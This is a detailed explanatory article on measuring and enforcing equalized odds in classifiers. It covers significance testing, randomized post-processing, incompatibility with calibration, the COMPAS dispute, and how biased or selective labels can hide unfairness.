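Even the clear results are weak evidence about equalized odds. The audit combined wrongful approvals and unnecessary referrals to a human into one error rate, so opposite gaps in the two could cancel out. With error rates of about 6 percent, a tolerance of 5 points would also allow one group almost twice the error rate of another.

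### Testing many groups

Each test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests on a perfectly fair classifier, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold for each would be 0.25 percent, and the hiring classifier's TPR gap would no longer be significant.

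A permutation test can be less wasteful. The analyst shuffles the group labels among the qualified applicants many times, records the largest TPR gap after each shuffle, and counts how often that gap is at least as large as the measured one. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) uses such a test to compare how soon people of different races reoffend. That test limits the chance of declaring any false disparity over the whole follow-up period, and it works in small samples.

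No test can find a disparity in a group that is too small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives the minimum sizes for acceptance rates. If a classifier rejects 90 percent of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the analyst can conclude that the classifier disadvantages it. If it rejects half of people overall, nine rejections in a group of ten are enough. The same arithmetic applies to error rates, but only the group's actual positives or actual negatives count towards the minimum.

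Ferrara and colleagues' test adapts to group size. It uses the standard formula when there are at least 30 accepted and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group. For smaller groups it uses Bayesian estimation, which starts from a range of possible rates and updates it with the data. They compared this test with a fixed limit of 10 points on differences in acceptance rates, using 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed limit flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while the adaptive test never did. For one large Adult group, the fixed limit missed a difference of less than 10 points that the adaptive test found statistically significant, though a difference of that size may or may not matter in practice.

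### Penalizing only the gaps that are certain

Developers often train classifiers with a penalty for unequal rates across groups. If the groups are small, the measured gaps are mostly noise, and penalizing them makes the classifier less accurate without making it fairer. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes penalizing mainly the gaps that the data can confirm.

It defines a gap's "significant excess" as the distance from zero to the nearer end of its confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. With 2,000 applicants, the hiring classifier's TPR gap has an excess of 2.7 points and its FPR gap an excess of 6.2 points. The training method, SAFER, applies its main penalty to gaps larger than chance could plausibly produce and a much weaker penalty to all gaps.

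The experiments mostly concerned TPR gaps across combinations of attributes such as race, sex and age. On each of five datasets, the researchers looked for settings that at least halved the average significant excess, then compared the resulting classifiers by log loss, which is lower for better predictions. SAFER had the lowest log loss on all five. Its lead was clear on Adult (0.383, against 0.411 for the next best method) but negligible on German Credit (0.535 against 0.536).

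The German Credit results show why SAFER ignores uncertain gaps. The dataset's 500 training cases fell into 32 groups with about 11 actual positives each, and almost none of the gaps were statistically significant. SAFER's log loss stayed at about 0.53 even with a strong penalty. Without the significance requirement, log loss rose to 0.69, which is what a model would get by giving everyone a probability of 50 percent.

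The drawback, as the researchers acknowledge, is that a real disparity in a small group can go uncorrected because nobody can confirm it. Significant excess is also a poor measure for comparing companies, since a company can score better just by having less data. With 200 applicants instead of 2,000, the hiring classifier would have the same measured gaps but a significant excess of zero.

### Tests based on cross-validation

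In cross-validation, an analyst divides the data into parts called folds, trains the model on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats until every fold has served as the test set. This gives one TPR and one FPR per group for each fold, but the results from different folds are not independent measurements.

Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, used 250 folds to test four models that predict whether people released from prison will reoffend. A positive prediction meant that the person would not. The study compared Black and White people's rates with t-tests, which divide a gap by its standard error, and found that all four models violated equalized odds. One of them, a random forest, had a TPR 8.8 points higher for White people, with a t statistic of 93.

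A t statistic of 93 is implausible here because it implies a standard error of about 0.1 points. Joshi gives the size of the dataset as 250,000, but the study's tables add up to 25,750 people, and the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), which published the data, reports roughly 26,000. Each fold therefore held about 103 people. If the TPRs were between 20 and 80 percent, they should have varied by at least 5 points from fold to fold, but the t statistic implies a variation of about 1 point. The standard error of the gap should have been at least 0.5 points, and it would have been above 0.1 even with 250,000 people.

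Part of the problem may be that folds are not independent, because any two models share most of their training data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a case in which intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10 percent of the time missed it 31 percent of the time. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested the usual 95 percent intervals on more than 1,800 datasets, and they contained the true value only 55 percent of the time. A well-known correction raised this to 76 percent. However, in both cases the intervals were too narrow by a factor of only 1.6 or 1.7, which would not explain an error of fivefold or more.

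The 8.8-point gap would still be significant with a standard error of 1 point, so the study's main finding probably holds. Joshi's smaller finding of significant "reverse discrimination" for logistic regression does not hold, because it rests on an FPR difference of 0.1 points, which is much smaller than a realistic standard error. The study also tested the equalized odds gaps only for harm to Black people, although the criterion forbids gaps in either direction.

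Cross-validation is also limited for audits because it estimates the average error of models trained on many possible datasets, not the error of the particular model that a company will use. Bates and colleagues prove this for linear regression and find the same more generally. To audit one classifier, it is better to set aside people whose data the developers never used in training and calculate the intervals from their counts.

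A wrong standard error can also hide a disparity. Huang and Hooker examined whether 34 car insurers in Illinois used other information as a stand-in for race when setting prices. The standard formula overstated the uncertainty and flagged none of them. With the corrected formula, the disparity was significant for all 34 insurers and large enough to matter for 16 of them.

### Filling in missing labels

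Labels are often the scarcest data. The hiring company knows its classifier's prediction for every applicant immediately, but it learns who was qualified much later, if at all. Ji and colleagues therefore use the unlabeled people too. Their method first compares the classifier's probabilities with the known labels in each group. This might show, for example, that people in group B who are given a 70 percent chance of being qualified are qualified 60 percent of the time. The method then applies the corrected probabilities to everyone without a label and estimates the gap between groups from the whole dataset.

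The new method can make the estimate much more accurate. With 200 labels from the Adult data, the ordinary estimate of a neural network's TPR gap between men and women was wrong by 16.3 points on average, compared with 4.3 points for the new method. For COMPAS, the new method reduced the average error from 10.0 to 1.9 points, but for gender in the German Credit data, it increased the error from 0.7 to 1.6 points.

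The method gives a probability for each possible size of gap, which is easier to interpret than a significance test. On a bank's marketing data, for example, it gave an 87 percent probability that the classifier's accuracy differed by less than 2 points between younger and older people.

These estimates depend on an assumed mathematical form for the relationship between stated and true probabilities. If the form is wrong, more unlabeled data will not fix the resulting error. Ji and colleagues found that their intervals became too narrow as the number of labels grew, and they suspect a wrong form is the reason. The labeled and unlabeled people must also come from the same population, which may not be true if the company only learns the outcomes of people it hired.

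### Missing or guessed group membership

Many organizations do not record race or other protected attributes. Some run the test only on people whose group they know, as Anterior did with the 13 percent of cases that stated race. The result then describes only those people, who may differ from the rest. Other organizations guess each person's group, for example from a name and address.

Random mistakes in guessing people's groups make a classifier look fairer. Suppose the hiring company guesses wrong for 20 percent of the people in each group, regardless of their qualifications or the classifier's decision. Each guessed group is then a mixture of the two real ones, so the measured rates move closer together. The TPR gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.2 and the FPR gap to 5.8, which raises the difference score from 90 to 94 percent.

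Mistakes in assigning people to groups can distort the gap in either direction if they depend on the classifier's decision. Suppose the company wrongly places 40 of group B's 200 qualified applicants in group A and makes no other mistakes. If the classifier accepted all 40, perhaps because it favors the same names that lead to the wrong guesses, the measured TPR gap would be 19 points. If it rejected all 40, group B's measured TPR would be 13 points higher than group A's.

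Some analysts use probabilities instead of firm guesses, so a person who is 70 percent likely to belong to group B counts as 0.7 of a member. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) notes that this still gives biased results unless the probabilities are perfectly accurate. The paper derives a formula for this bias in a broad class of measures, including FPRs and false-negative rates. The formula depends on two quantities that the analyst usually can't observe, but the analyst can try a range of plausible values for them and report how much the gap might change.

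A larger sample does not reduce this kind of error, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. Any report of the interval should therefore include that range of possible bias. Asking even a modest random sample of applicants which group they belong to would let the company check how often its guesses are wrong and whether the mistakes are related to the classifier's decisions.

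## What has to be given up to make error rates equal?

A company can remove a confirmed gap in its classifier's error rates by changing some decisions at random, but this makes the classifier less accurate. The hiring classifier would make 470 wrong decisions instead of 370, and nobody in group B would benefit. The company can avoid this loss of accuracy only by predicting better for group B.

When base rates differ, equalizing error rates also usually makes a positive prediction less reliable in one group than in another, which conflicts with another kind of fairness. Better engineering can't remove this conflict unless it makes predictions nearly perfect. The conflict was at the center of the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending.

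### Equalizing error rates with random decisions

Hardt and colleagues proposed the adjustment together with the criterion. It is a post-processing method, which changes a classifier's decisions without changing the classifier itself. The company needs to know the classifier's TPR and FPR in each group, and which group each applicant belongs to.

The company begins by plotting the points it can reach without any randomness. There are four simple policies for each group.

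| Policy | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Follow the classifier | 10%, 80% | 20%, 70% |
| Do the opposite of the classifier | 90%, 20% | 80%, 30% |
| Accept everyone | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The company can then mix these policies. If it follows the classifier for a random half of group A and accepts the other half, group A's FPR is 55 percent and its TPR is 90 percent, halfway between the two policies. By varying the mix, the company can reach any combination of FPR and TPR inside the four-sided region whose corners are these policies.

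Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the company must choose a point that lies in both regions. Here that can be any point in group B's region, which lies entirely inside group A's because the classifier is better at telling qualified from unqualified people in group A.

Finally, the company picks the common point with the lowest weighted total of errors, which is always at a corner of the overlap. If all errors are weighted equally, this is group B's current point, with an FPR of 20 percent and a TPR of 70 percent. It produces 470 errors among the 2,000 applicants, compared with 700 for rejecting everyone and 1,300 for accepting everyone.

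Nothing changes for group B. To move group A to the same point, the company needs two probabilities: the chance *a* that it confirms an acceptance, and the chance *r* that it accepts someone the classifier rejected. They must satisfy

0.8a + 0.2r = 0.7 (the new TPR)

0.1a + 0.9r = 0.2 (the new FPR)

The solution is a = 0.843 and r = 0.129, so the company reverses about 16 percent of group A's acceptances and 13 percent of its rejections. Of the 450 people in group A whom the classifier accepted, 71 lose their places, 63 of them qualified. Another 71 people from group A take those places, 58 of them unqualified.

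The best common point can change if some errors are worse than others. If wrongly accepting someone is more than about 1.9 times as bad as wrongly rejecting someone, the best common point for this classifier is to reject everybody. If a wrongful rejection is at least five times as bad as a wrongful acceptance, it is to accept everybody. In both cases equalized odds would make an otherwise useful classifier useless.

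A company that has a predicted probability or risk score for each person, not just a decision, can give each group its own decision threshold, or use two thresholds and a lottery for the people between them. It can then reach any error rates for a group that lie between the diagonal and that group's ROC curve. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best possible prediction from the available data, this adjustment gives the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds. A company with such a score would gain nothing by retraining its model on the same data with a fairness constraint.

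### Leveling down

Philosophers call it "leveling down" to create equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. The adjustment to the hiring classifier does this, at least among qualified applicants. Fifty fewer qualified people from group A get a job, while qualified people in group B have the same chance as before.

The table compares it with two alternatives.

| Approach | TPR in A and B | FPR in A and B | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total errors |
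|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current decisions | 80%, 70% | 10%, 20% | 150 | 220 | 370 |
| Equalized odds by randomizing A | 70%, 70% | 20%, 20% | 250 | 220 | 470 |
| Equal opportunity by randomizing A | 70%, 70% | 8.75%, 20% | 194 | 220 | 414 |
| Better prediction in B | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% | 150 | 120 | 270 |

Equal opportunity gives up less because it doesn't require equal FPRs. The company only has to reject one in eight of the people it now accepts from group A. This still levels down, since qualified people in group A lose the same 50 places, but the company no longer has to hire extra unqualified people from group A to match group B's FPR.

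Moving group A only halfway to group B's point would raise the difference score from 90 to 95 percent and add 50 errors, instead of the 100 added by moving it all the way.

Hardt and colleagues used data on American credit scores to estimate how much equalizing error rates would cost a lender. They assumed that a loan was worth making if the borrower had at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. The lender would earn the most by choosing the most profitable score threshold for each racial group separately.

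| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for every group | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds cost the lender nearly three times as much as equal opportunity. The score predicted default best for white people, but equalized odds required the lender to classify everyone, in the paper's words, "as poorly as the hardest group". The lender also became more cautious, which made it slightly harder for reliable borrowers of every race to get a loan.

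Hardt and colleagues regard this loss as partly an advantage. Without a fairness requirement, a lender may decide that predicting well for a small group isn't worth the effort, and the group's reliable borrowers bear the consequences. Under equalized odds, poor prediction for one group reduces the lender's profit from every group, so the lender has a strong reason to collect better data. The hiring company would have the same incentive, because it would make 200 fewer errors by lowering its error rates in group B to those in group A than by randomizing.

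This argument works best when the company can improve its predictions and bears the consequences of its own errors. The hiring company bears some of them, because it employs more unqualified people. But a lottery also denies jobs to 63 qualified people from group A, who cannot improve the classifier. If nobody can find better data on group B, these people from group A lose out with no prospect of benefiting others. Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better features and more data first, and using the adjustment only when that is no longer an option.

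### Is it fair to decide by lottery?

Randomizing decisions equalizes the groups' error rates, but it can treat very similar people differently. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loan classifier that uses two thresholds per group and the same lottery for everyone between them.

In their example, white applicants with credit scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50 percent chance of a loan, although the one scoring 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. People between the thresholds also gain nothing by improving their credit unless they cross the upper one.

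Small and colleagues also object that the lotteries differ by group. In the example, some black applicants have a 97.2 percent chance of a loan and some white applicants have a 50 percent chance, but neither chance is available to the other group. The adjusted hiring classifier has the same problem. An applicant in group A whom the classifier rejects still has a 13 percent chance of a job, while a rejected applicant in group B has none.

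Their solution is to replace the fixed lottery with a smooth curve, so that a slightly higher score always brings a slightly better chance. They tested it on credit scores for four racial groups and on COMPAS scores for combinations of race and sex. In both cases they treated similar people more consistently while preserving accuracy and equalized odds.

This removes the sudden jumps, but chance still decides some cases, and the groups still face different curves. It also requires a score, because a company that has only "accept" or "reject" for each applicant can't tell who came close.

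### Changing how the model is trained

Developers can instead build fairness into training, usually with penalties like those in the previous section. They can also use adversarial training, in which a second model predicts people's groups from the main model's output, and the main model is trained to make those predictions less accurate. The review *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* describes how Pfohl and colleagues used adversarial training to predict heart disease from the records of more than 250,000 patients. Among patients who developed the disease, the method reduced the difference between men's and women's predicted risks by almost two thirds, but it made little difference to the gaps by race.

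There is no standard amount that has to be given up to equalize error rates. The amount can depend on the method, as the comparison of SAFER with other training methods showed. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for reducing bias over the past 15 years, and that a method that suits one setting may not suit another. Researchers also tend to compare new methods with a small set of old ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019.

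Medical studies from 2022 found substantial drawbacks to equalizing error rates. A team at Stanford examined a calculator that doctors use to decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The calculator estimates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The researchers used data on more than 25,000 patients to compare two ways of making it fairer to Black women, white women, Black men and white men. One was to train it to have similar error rates in all four groups. The other was to recalibrate it, which means adjusting its estimates in each group to match how often people in that group became ill.

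Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) reports that the equalized odds model would have led doctors to overprescribe statins to some patients and underprescribe them to others more than the recalibrated model would have. Recalibration brought treatment of low-risk patients closer to medical guidelines but left differences in error rates, especially among high-risk patients.

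Guidelines for prescribing statins tie treatment to particular levels of risk, such as 7.5 percent, at which the expected benefits outweigh the side effects. They work only if 7.5 percent means the same thing for everyone. Suppose a model equalizes error rates by reporting 7.5 percent for women whose real risk is 4 percent and for men whose real risk is 12 percent. Doctors who follow the guidelines will treat some women who don't need statins and fail to treat some men who do.

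Members of the same team also studied predictions of death in the hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022) reports that methods that reduced differences between groups lowered performance on several measures and could make predictions worse for everyone. It concludes that no technical solution to unfairness in these models avoids a loss of accuracy. This is a fair warning about methods that only penalize differences, but it is too sweeping if it includes collecting better data, which can reduce both errors and gaps between groups, as in the last row of the hiring table.

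### Why calibrated scores have unequal errors

The statin calculator depends on calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match actual rates in every group. If a calibrated model assigns each of 100 people in group A a 70 percent chance of being qualified, about 70 of them are qualified, and the same holds for group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that calibration and equal error rates are almost always incompatible. Their version of equal error rates requires qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people to do so as well. Equalized odds for scores is stricter because it requires the whole distribution of scores to match, so a score that fails their version also fails equalized odds.

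The proof begins with the total of all the scores in a group. Ten people with a score of 70 percent have a total score of 7, and if the model is calibrated, 7 of them are qualified on average. The same holds for every other score, so the group's total score must equal its number of qualified people.

Let x be the average score of unqualified people and y the average score of qualified people. Group A has 500 of each, and group B has 800 unqualified people and 200 qualified ones. If x and y are the same in both groups, then

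500x + 500y = 500 (group A)

800x + 200y = 200 (group B)

The upper equation simplifies to x = 1 − y and the lower one to 4x = 1 − y. Both can hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the model must predict perfectly, giving every qualified person a score of 100 percent and every unqualified person a score of zero.

For any group with base rate p, the same reasoning gives

(1 − p)x + py = p

If the two groups have the same base rate, their equations are identical and many values of x and y satisfy them. The simplest solution is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three fairness conditions but gives the company no information about individuals. The three conditions can all hold only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

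The conflict shrinks as the model predicts better. If qualified people in both groups have an average score of 70 percent, the average for unqualified people must be 30 percent in group A and 7.5 percent in group B. If qualified people average 90 percent instead, the averages for unqualified people fall to 10 and 2.5 percent. The ratio is still four to one, but the gap has shrunk from 22.5 to 7.5 percentage points.

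The proof holds for any method of producing the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it also applies to human decision-makers, so replacing the model with a panel of recruiters who estimate probabilities would not avoid the problem.

### Why equal error rates make predictions unequally reliable

Many classifiers produce only a decision. For these, the closest counterpart of calibration is equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this predictive parity and derives an equation that links PPV to the error rates.

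In a group with base rate p, true positives make up p × TPR of the group, and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for the FPR gives

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only p ÷ (1 − p), the odds that a member of the group is positive, can differ on the right side of the equation. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher FPR, unless the classifier makes no false positives.

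The hiring classifier shows the same conflict, but with equal error rates and unequal PPVs. After the adjustment, both groups have a TPR of 70 percent and an FPR of 20 percent. The company accepts 350 qualified and 100 unqualified people from group A, which gives a PPV of 78 percent. It accepts 140 qualified and 160 unqualified people from group B, which gives a PPV of 47 percent. A manager who knows only that someone was accepted and which group they belong to has good reason to trust the decision more if the person is from group A. Kleinberg and colleagues give this incentive to treat people differently as a reason to want calibration.

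To raise group B's PPV to 78 percent without lowering its TPR, the company would have to cut the group's FPR from 20 to 5 percent, which it can't do by randomizing. It also can't sensibly lower group A's PPV to 47 percent, because half of group A is qualified, so even a lottery would have a PPV of 50 percent.

Better prediction reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. If the company improved its classifier until group B had group A's original error rates, the PPVs would be 89 percent in group A and 67 percent in group B.

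Equal PPV and calibration are related, but a calibrated score can still have unequal PPVs at a given threshold. This is because the people above the threshold may be mostly borderline cases in one group and mostly high scorers in the other.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica accused it of bias against black defendants, and Northpointe, the company that made it, rejected the accusation. Both sides' statistics were accurate but measured different things.

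ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with criminal records. They counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS classes as medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They counted a person as having reoffended if he or she was arrested again within two years, excluding minor matters such as traffic tickets.

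| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely to have a low score. These rates give COMPAS a difference score of 79 percent and a ratio score of 52 percent.

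Northpointe replied that a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both races, as the PPVs show. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis found that the scores were also well calibrated. Chouldechova confirmed that the scores were approximately calibrated and that the PPVs were similar whenever "high risk" meant a score above 4 or above some higher cutoff.

Some critics said that ProPublica should have counted only scores above 7 as high risk, instead of using a lower cutoff. Chouldechova found that the error rates differed at every cutoff. With base rates of 51 and 39 percent, the error rates had to differ at any cutoff where the positive predictive values were equal.

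ProPublica also mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The mistake hardly affects the FPR or the false-negative rate, because each is calculated only among people with the same label. It does inflate the PPV, which depends on the mix of reoffenders and others. If the error rates stayed the same, correcting the mistake would lower the overall PPV from 61 to about 52 percent. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the PPVs that support Northpointe's defense are probably too high for both races.

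Unequal error rates can cause harm even when PPVs are equal. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which everyone above the cutoff receives a longer penalty than everyone below it. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty differs between the races by the difference in penalties times the FPR gap. If a high score added ten months, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.1 months more on average than their white counterparts. If a high score instead brings help, such as a place in a program to prevent reoffending, a false positive may be a benefit.

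### How close to equal can the error rates be?

The incompatibility results concern exact equality, but real audits accept small gaps. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a similar limit applies to approximate fairness. A score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. As stated, their theorem doesn't give a practical threshold for what counts as close.

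For a classifier with equal PPVs, Chouldechova's equation gives a more specific answer. Dividing the equation for group A by the equation for group B leaves

FPR of A ÷ FPR of B = (TPR of A ÷ TPR of B) × (odds of A ÷ odds of B)

In the hiring example, the odds of being qualified are 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the last factor is 4. If the TPRs are equal, group A's FPR must be four times group B's, which gives a ratio score of 25 percent. Splitting the factor evenly, with an FPR twice as high in group A and a TPR twice as high in group B, raises the score to 50 percent. No classifier with equal PPVs can score higher for these groups unless it makes no false positives.

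With equal PPVs and the COMPAS base rates, the highest possible ratio score is 78 percent. If one group's base rate is 50 percent, the other's must be between about 45 and 55 percent to allow a ratio score of 90 percent with equal PPVs.

When both FPRs are small, the difference score can be much higher than the ratio score. If the hiring classifier had a PPV of 95 percent and a TPR of 70 percent in both groups, the FPRs would be 3.7 and 0.9 percent, giving a difference score of 97 percent but still a ratio score of 25 percent. A developer can therefore truthfully report equal PPVs and a difference score above 90 percent even when base rates are far apart.

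Different base rates also do not always explain the whole gap in error rates. If PPVs and TPRs were equal, the COMPAS base rates would make the FPR for black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also identified a larger share of the black defendants who went on to reoffend.

We can use ProPublica's counts to calculate what would have been given up under other choices. The middle column below shows the results of the 2016 adjustment. The last column shows the results of randomly changing decisions for black defendants only, until the PPVs match and both gaps are below 10 points.

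| | Actual classifications | Equal error rates | Equal PPVs and small gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, black and white | 45%, 23% | 38%, 38% | 32%, 23% |
| TPR, black and white | 72%, 52% | 62%, 62% | 44%, 52% |
| PPV, black and white | 63%, 59% | 63%, 51% | 59%, 59% |
| Difference score | 79% | 100% | 91% |
| Errors among 6,150 people | 2,147 | 2,361 | 2,453 |

To equalize the error rates, a court would have to ignore about 15 percent of the medium and high scores given to black defendants and treat 19 percent of the white defendants with low scores (311 people) as high-risk. Of those 311, 221 would not have been arrested again. The adjustment lowers the FPR for black defendants by 7 points, so some people in the group with more false positives benefit, unlike in the hiring example. But it also widens the PPV gap from 4 to 12 points, which would give Northpointe's side a stronger complaint.

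The last column approximately satisfies both sides, but only by making the classifications much worse. The court would ignore 44 percent of the medium and high scores given to black defendants and miss more than half of those who reoffend. These figures assume that the court sees only whether a score is above the cutoff. A court that used the full ten-point scale might do better.

### Demographic parity adds a further conflict

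A company that gives up equal PPVs may still want to accept the same share of each group. But equal acceptance rates conflict with equalized odds when base rates differ.

Bargh and colleagues show this conflict as a graph. If a company decides to accept a fixed share q of a group with base rate p, its possible error rates lie on the line

TPR = q ÷ p − (1 ÷ p − 1) × FPR

Suppose the company accepts 40 percent of each group. In group A, each extra point of FPR lowers the TPR by one point, because each additional unqualified person takes the place of a qualified one and the group has equal numbers of both. In group B, which has four times as many unqualified people as qualified ones, it lowers the TPR by four points. The two groups can have the same TPR and the same FPR only if both rates are 40 percent, which is the result of a lottery.

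Calibration also conflicts with demographic parity. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the average of a calibrated score equals the base rate, so groups with different base rates can't have the same average score. Bargh and colleagues recommend that organizations examine base rates before enforcing demographic parity, because equal acceptance rates can make error rates unequal even when nobody has the labels to measure them.

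## What can a high score fail to detect?

An equalized odds score compares decisions with recorded labels for the people in the test, using groups the analyst chose. A classifier can therefore score 100 percent and still treat a group badly. The labels may be wrong, or they may record the wrong outcome. The unfairness may affect people the analyst did not compare, or it may arise only after the test. The score also doesn't measure any harm other than wrong decisions. A larger sample reduces sampling error but none of these problems.

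### Wrong labels

The hiring example has so far assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that the labels are recruiters' opinions, and that the recruiters wrongly rated 200 qualified people in group B as unqualified because they distrusted those people's colleges. Group B then has 400 qualified members, but only 200 are labeled qualified.

A classifier trained on these ratings, with applicants' places of study as an input, may learn the prejudice too. Suppose that in group B it accepts 160 of the 200 people the recruiters rated as qualified, 20 of the 200 qualified people they underrated, and 60 of the 600 unqualified people. On the recorded labels, its TPR is 80 percent and its FPR is 10 percent (80 of 800), the same as in group A, so the difference score is 100 percent. On the true labels, its TPR in group B is only 45 percent (180 of 400).

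The table compares this classifier with one that ignores colleges and one that is always right. Group A's labels are correct throughout.

| Classifier | Recorded TPR, A and B | Recorded FPR, A and B | Recorded score | True TPR, A and B | True FPR, A and B | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the recruiters | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% | 100% | 80%, 45% | 10%, 10% | 65% |
| Ignores colleges | 80%, 80% | 10%, 27.5% | 82.5% | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% | 100% |
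| Always right | 100%, 100% | 0%, 25% | 75% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100% |

The only unfair classifier has the best recorded score, and the perfect one has the worst.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a general version of this result. If someone randomly marks qualified members of one group as unqualified, no classifier can have a TPR of 100 percent and an FPR of zero on that group's recorded labels. Enforcing equalized odds therefore rules out the best classifier. Equal opportunity still permits it, because the TPR is calculated only from people recorded as qualified, and in this model all of those people are qualified. But this protection against biased labels depends on the mistakes being random. The classifier that copies the recruiters also satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels, because the recruiters' mistakes follow a pattern that it can learn.

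In experiments, *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) added errors to a minority group's labels and found that enforcing equalized odds did not recover the best classifier. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found that decision thresholds chosen under demographic parity were more robust to mislabeling. However, neither demographic parity nor equal error rates were robust in general when a disadvantaged group's features, such as test scores, were mismeasured.

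To find wrong labels, the company needs a second, better measurement. It could give a work test to a random sample of applicants from each group and have assessors mark the results without knowing anyone's group or earlier rating. Of every 100 people in group B whom recruiters rated unqualified, about 25 would turn out to be qualified, compared with none in group A. Statistical analysis of the existing data is less conclusive. *How to be fair?* (2024) derives conditions under which biased labeling of groups with equal base rates could have produced a given dataset, but a dataset that meets them may have another explanation.

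### Outcomes known only for selected people

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the bank tests a classifier only on people that classifier approved, everyone in the test has a positive prediction. The TPR and the FPR are then 100 percent in every group, and so is the score.

More often, a bank tests a new classifier on people its loan officers previously approved. Suppose the officers lent only to applicants with long credit histories, and each group has 500 applicants who would repay a loan.

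| Applicants who would repay | Group A | Group B | Share the new classifier approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 450 | 100 | 90% |
| Short credit history | 50 | 400 | 30% |

The new classifier has a TPR of 90 percent in both groups among past borrowers who repaid, but among everyone who would repay, its TPR is 84 percent in group A (420 of 500) and 42 percent in group B (210 of 500). A common remedy for unrepresentative data is to give extra weight to past borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants, but that can't help here because the bank has no past borrowers with short histories.

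The most direct way to check outcomes for people the bank would otherwise reject is to approve a small random sample of them and see who repays. The bank will lose money on some of these loans, and few organizations could do the same when a wrong decision endangers people. A cheaper check is to see whether they repaid other lenders. The credit data that Hardt and colleagues used recorded defaults on any account, so it could include people a particular lender had refused. It would still provide little information about people every lender refused.

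### Accurate predictions of the wrong outcome

Labels can be accurate and still record the wrong outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The extra care was meant for people with complex medical needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

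The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm passed a calibration test on cost, because Black and White patients with the same risk score later had roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But the algorithm failed the equivalent test on health. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, where patients automatically qualified for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

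The results differ because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination may have reduced the care Black patients received.

The study did not test equalized odds, so it doesn't show whether the system met that criterion. But an equalized odds test with high cost as the label could easily have missed the problem. It would count a very ill patient who received little treatment as an actual negative, and would count leaving that patient out of the program as a correct decision.

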